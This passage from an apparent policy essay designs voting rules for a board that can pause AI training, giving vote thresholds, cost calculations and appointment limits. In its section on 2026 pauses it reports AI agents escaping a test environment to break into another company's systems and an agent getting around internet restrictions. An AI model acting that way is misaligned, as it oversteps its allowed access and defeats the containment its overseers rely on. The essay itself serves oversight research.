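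A higher threshold would have prevented the removal but could not have made it last. The board could have ordered a training pause by the same four votes, and employees and investors could have resisted it in the same way. They might have accepted a pause, since it is a smaller imposition than losing a chief executive. Still, a board that can halt a company needs outside support to withstand such pressure, such as a regulator that enforces its orders.

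### The pauses of 2026

Companies have since paused some of their own work. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned run. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models after an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access.

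Axios describes the first pause as the company's decision, which leaves open whether executives, directors or the safety committee made it. If executives decide on the next pause, they can end it as soon as they wish, whereas directors would need a majority to agree. According to AP, OpenAI said it would end the September pause when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so the developer also decided when its own halt should end.

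OpenAI's formal pledge to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk in its safety policy has a similar weakness. Fortune (2026) reported in July that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face episode might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed it. Such a pledge has no effect until someone declares that the condition has been met, so a board needs the power to make that finding itself.

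Two leading developers paused some of their most valuable work for weeks and stayed in business, so a developer could probably withstand a wrongful pause of a few days. But those two chose when to pause and what to stop, and an outside board might choose worse.

### A model rule for seven members

The following rule is for a national board with legal authority over one or more developers. It covers training and a company's internal use of its models. It excludes services the public already uses, because a sudden shutdown could harm people who depend on them.

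1. *Short pause.* Any three members can pause an activity for 72 hours. Nobody can lift this pause early, and members can't repeat it without new evidence.
2. *Extension.* Four members can extend the pause. They must name the tests or information that would settle the question, and the board must vote on resuming at least every 60 days.
3. *Resumption.* Five members can end an extended pause at any time. After six months, four can.
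4. *Permanent withdrawal.* Six members can withdraw the developer's permission for good, after a hearing and a pause of at least 60 days. All seven seats must have a voting member or substitute.
5. *Absences and vacancies.* A substitute from a published list, in a fixed order, takes the place of any member who is unreachable for 12 hours and fills any empty seat. If the list runs out, an extension needs half of the remaining members, rounded up and never fewer than three. Resumption needs two-thirds of them, rounded up, or a majority after six months.
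6. *Conflicts of interest.* A member with a financial tie to the developer or a competitor, or who recently worked for either, gives up her seat to a substitute for that case. Refusing to attend doesn't count as a conflict.
7. *Defaults.* Without three votes for a pause, the activity continues. If the board votes on an extension and it fails, the activity can resume after the 72 hours. If the board can't hold that vote in time, the pause lasts up to seven more days. An extended pause continues until enough members vote to resume.
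8. *Amendments.* Changing any of these numbers takes six votes, and no change applies to a pause already in force.

The rule for absences follows the error-cost formula. If a missed halt does 20 times as much harm as a wrongful one, the best threshold for three to seven members is half of them, rounded up. That means four votes with seven members, three with six or five, and two with four or three. The three-vote minimum is stricter than the formula when four or fewer members remain, so that two people can't impose a months-long pause.

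### Where the numbers come from

The short pause needs three votes because acting quickly is worth more than the small gain in accuracy from a fourth. In the earlier example, a real danger causes $3.5 million of harm a day and a pause costs about $170,000 a day. Over 1,000 cases, of which 50 warrant a halt, a 72-hour pause has a net benefit of about $415 million under a three-vote rule and $421 million under a four-vote rule. If waiting for the fourth vote delays the pause by more than about an hour, the three-vote rule is better. A two-vote rule would yield only $297 million, so it is worth waiting up to about 20 hours for the third vote.

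An extension needs four votes. This is the best threshold at the earlier cost ratio of 20, and it is also the threshold that gives members a reason to vote according to their own evidence.

The earlier calculation gave a threshold of six votes for resuming at the same cost ratio. The model rule sets the threshold at five, despite somewhat greater harm from errors, because a six-vote rule would give members a stronger reason to oppose an extension they expect to be hard to end.

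The threshold changes to four votes after six months because of competition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. After that, a needless pause would hurt the developer more, and a justified one might prevent less harm because a rival could build the same system. A board with authority over every serious competitor should keep the threshold at five.

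Requiring six votes to withdraw permission looks high for a case that has already passed two votes. If the members have gathered new evidence, six is best only when a wrongful withdrawal is about 100 to 950 times as harmful as a failure to withdraw. That ratio is plausible because a dangerous activity stays paused even if the vote fails, so failing to withdraw does little harm. If the board lacks the power to keep the pause in place, the threshold should be lower.

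The table gives the range of relative costs for which each number of votes is best. The first two rows assume that 5 per cent of cases warrant a halt. The other rows assume that members vote on new evidence and that 58 per cent of cases warrant a halt, which is the share among cases in which at least four members have voted to halt.

| Decision | Votes (of 7) | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Short pause | 3 | A missed halt is 22 to 209 times as costly as a wrongful one, or a fourth vote would take over an hour |
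| Extension | 4 | A missed halt is 2.4 to 22 times as costly as a wrongful one |
| Resumption in the first six months | 5 | A mistaken restart is 0.9 to 8 times as costly as a needless continuation |
| Resumption after six months | 4 | A needless continuation is 1.2 to 11 times as costly as a mistaken restart |
| Permanent withdrawal | 6 | A wrongful withdrawal is 102 to 951 times as costly as a failure to withdraw |

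Other assumptions could change the number of votes required. At a cost ratio of 20, three votes would be best for an extension if staff screened cases so well that 20 per cent of those reaching the board warranted a halt, or if members' errors were as correlated as those of the language models discussed earlier. Someone who believes that a missed halt could lead to human extinction will put the ratio far above 22 and want fewer than four votes, while someone who thinks current fears are exaggerated may want five or more. The formula can't settle that disagreement, but it shows how much their ratios must differ to justify different thresholds.

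### Needless halts and blocked ones

If the board considered 40 cases a year under the model rule, it would impose between five and six needless short pauses, which would stop work for about 17 days in total. It would also wrongly extend a pause about 1.3 times a year, and if each extension lasted 60 days, developers would lose another 76 days of work. If all 76 days fell on the country's leading developer each year, it could lose a six-month lead in less than two and a half years.

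The Standard's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026) reports that the Trump administration rejected calls to slow AI development because a pause could let China close the gap. Board members could also vote for a halt to hurt a competitor or a political opponent, and with a low threshold, fewer of them would be needed to impose one.

Requiring five votes for an extension would reduce needless pauses from 76 days a year to about 11, but it would increase missed dangers from one every four years to about one every 17 months. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad the missed danger would be. Some governments might accept it if the danger were a damaging but recoverable security breach, but 65 extra days of progress a year would do little to make up for an irreversible loss of control over an AI system.

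The five-vote rule also makes it easier for a developer to avoid a halt, since three sympathetic members can block one, compared with four under the four-vote rule. Former employees may be sympathetic without being corrupt, because they trust the company's explanations too readily. The field has few experts, so many suitable candidates will have worked for a leading developer.

Concern about rivals is a better reason to widen the board's authority than to raise its voting threshold. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said a slower pace would be safer but that they couldn't slow down unilaterally. If a pause also bound their competitors, each company would lose less from a mistaken pause, and the best threshold would be lower. Until the board can bind competitors, it could reduce the loss by pausing only the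 training run or capability that worries it. Altman has likewise distinguished "pacing" development from stopping it, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*.

### Who appoints the members, and what they see

The number of votes required may matter much less than who sits on the board and what information they get. The earlier formulas allow a rough test of this. The table compares the usual board with three others. On one, two members always vote against a halt, and on another, two always vote for a halt. On the third, better evidence lets every member catch 80 per cent of warranted cases and raise false alarms in 10 per cent of unwarranted ones. Each cell gives the share of warranted cases that the board halts, followed by the share of unwarranted cases that it halts.

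| Board | 3 votes needed | 4 votes needed | 5 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven independent members | 97% / 15% | 87% / 3% | 65% / 0.5% |
| Two always vote against | 84% / 6% | 53% / 0.7% | 17% / 0.03% |
| Two always vote for | 99.8% / 67% | 97% / 26% | 84% / 6% |
| Better evidence | 99.5% / 3% | 97% / 0.3% | 85% / 0.02% |

Under a four-vote rule, two members who always side with the developer cut the share of justified halts that the board orders from 87 to 53 per cent. Raising the threshold to five on an independent board cuts it only to 65 per cent. Better evidence reduces both missed halts and unjustified ones, which no change in the threshold can do if members vote as before. The objection is therefore largely right, but a drafter who knows which way two members lean can correct for much of the effect. If the two will always oppose a halt, a three-vote rule brings the share of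 justified halts ordered back to 84 per cent. If the drafter guesses wrong and they always favour a halt, the board would stop 67 per cent of safe activities under that rule.

Limits on appointments are safer because they limit an appointer's influence over both pausing and resuming. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the US board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities, where no more than three of the five members can belong to one party. Under the model rule, no person or institution should appoint more than two of the seven members. Two members chosen by the same appointer then can't impose a short pause alone or prevent resumption, although they could block a permanent withdrawal. This limit requires at least four appointers, who should also fill the substitute list in the same proportions.

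Schuett and colleagues suggest that removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and never a disagreement with her decisions. Otherwise, a developer or government that couldn't win a vote could replace the members who opposed it.

A voting threshold also can't help a board stop a decision it doesn't know about. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who removed Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In 2022 the weapons company Axon announced plans for drones armed with tasers without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned.

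The model rule should therefore require developers to notify the board before each large training run and each new internal use of a model, and to report serious incidents within hours. Members should be able to question staff without managers present, and staff should be able to bring concerns directly to any member. If a developer withholds information that the board has requested, two votes instead of three should be enough for a short pause. The lower threshold gives the developer a reason to cooperate, and something is more likely to be wrong when a company won't answer.
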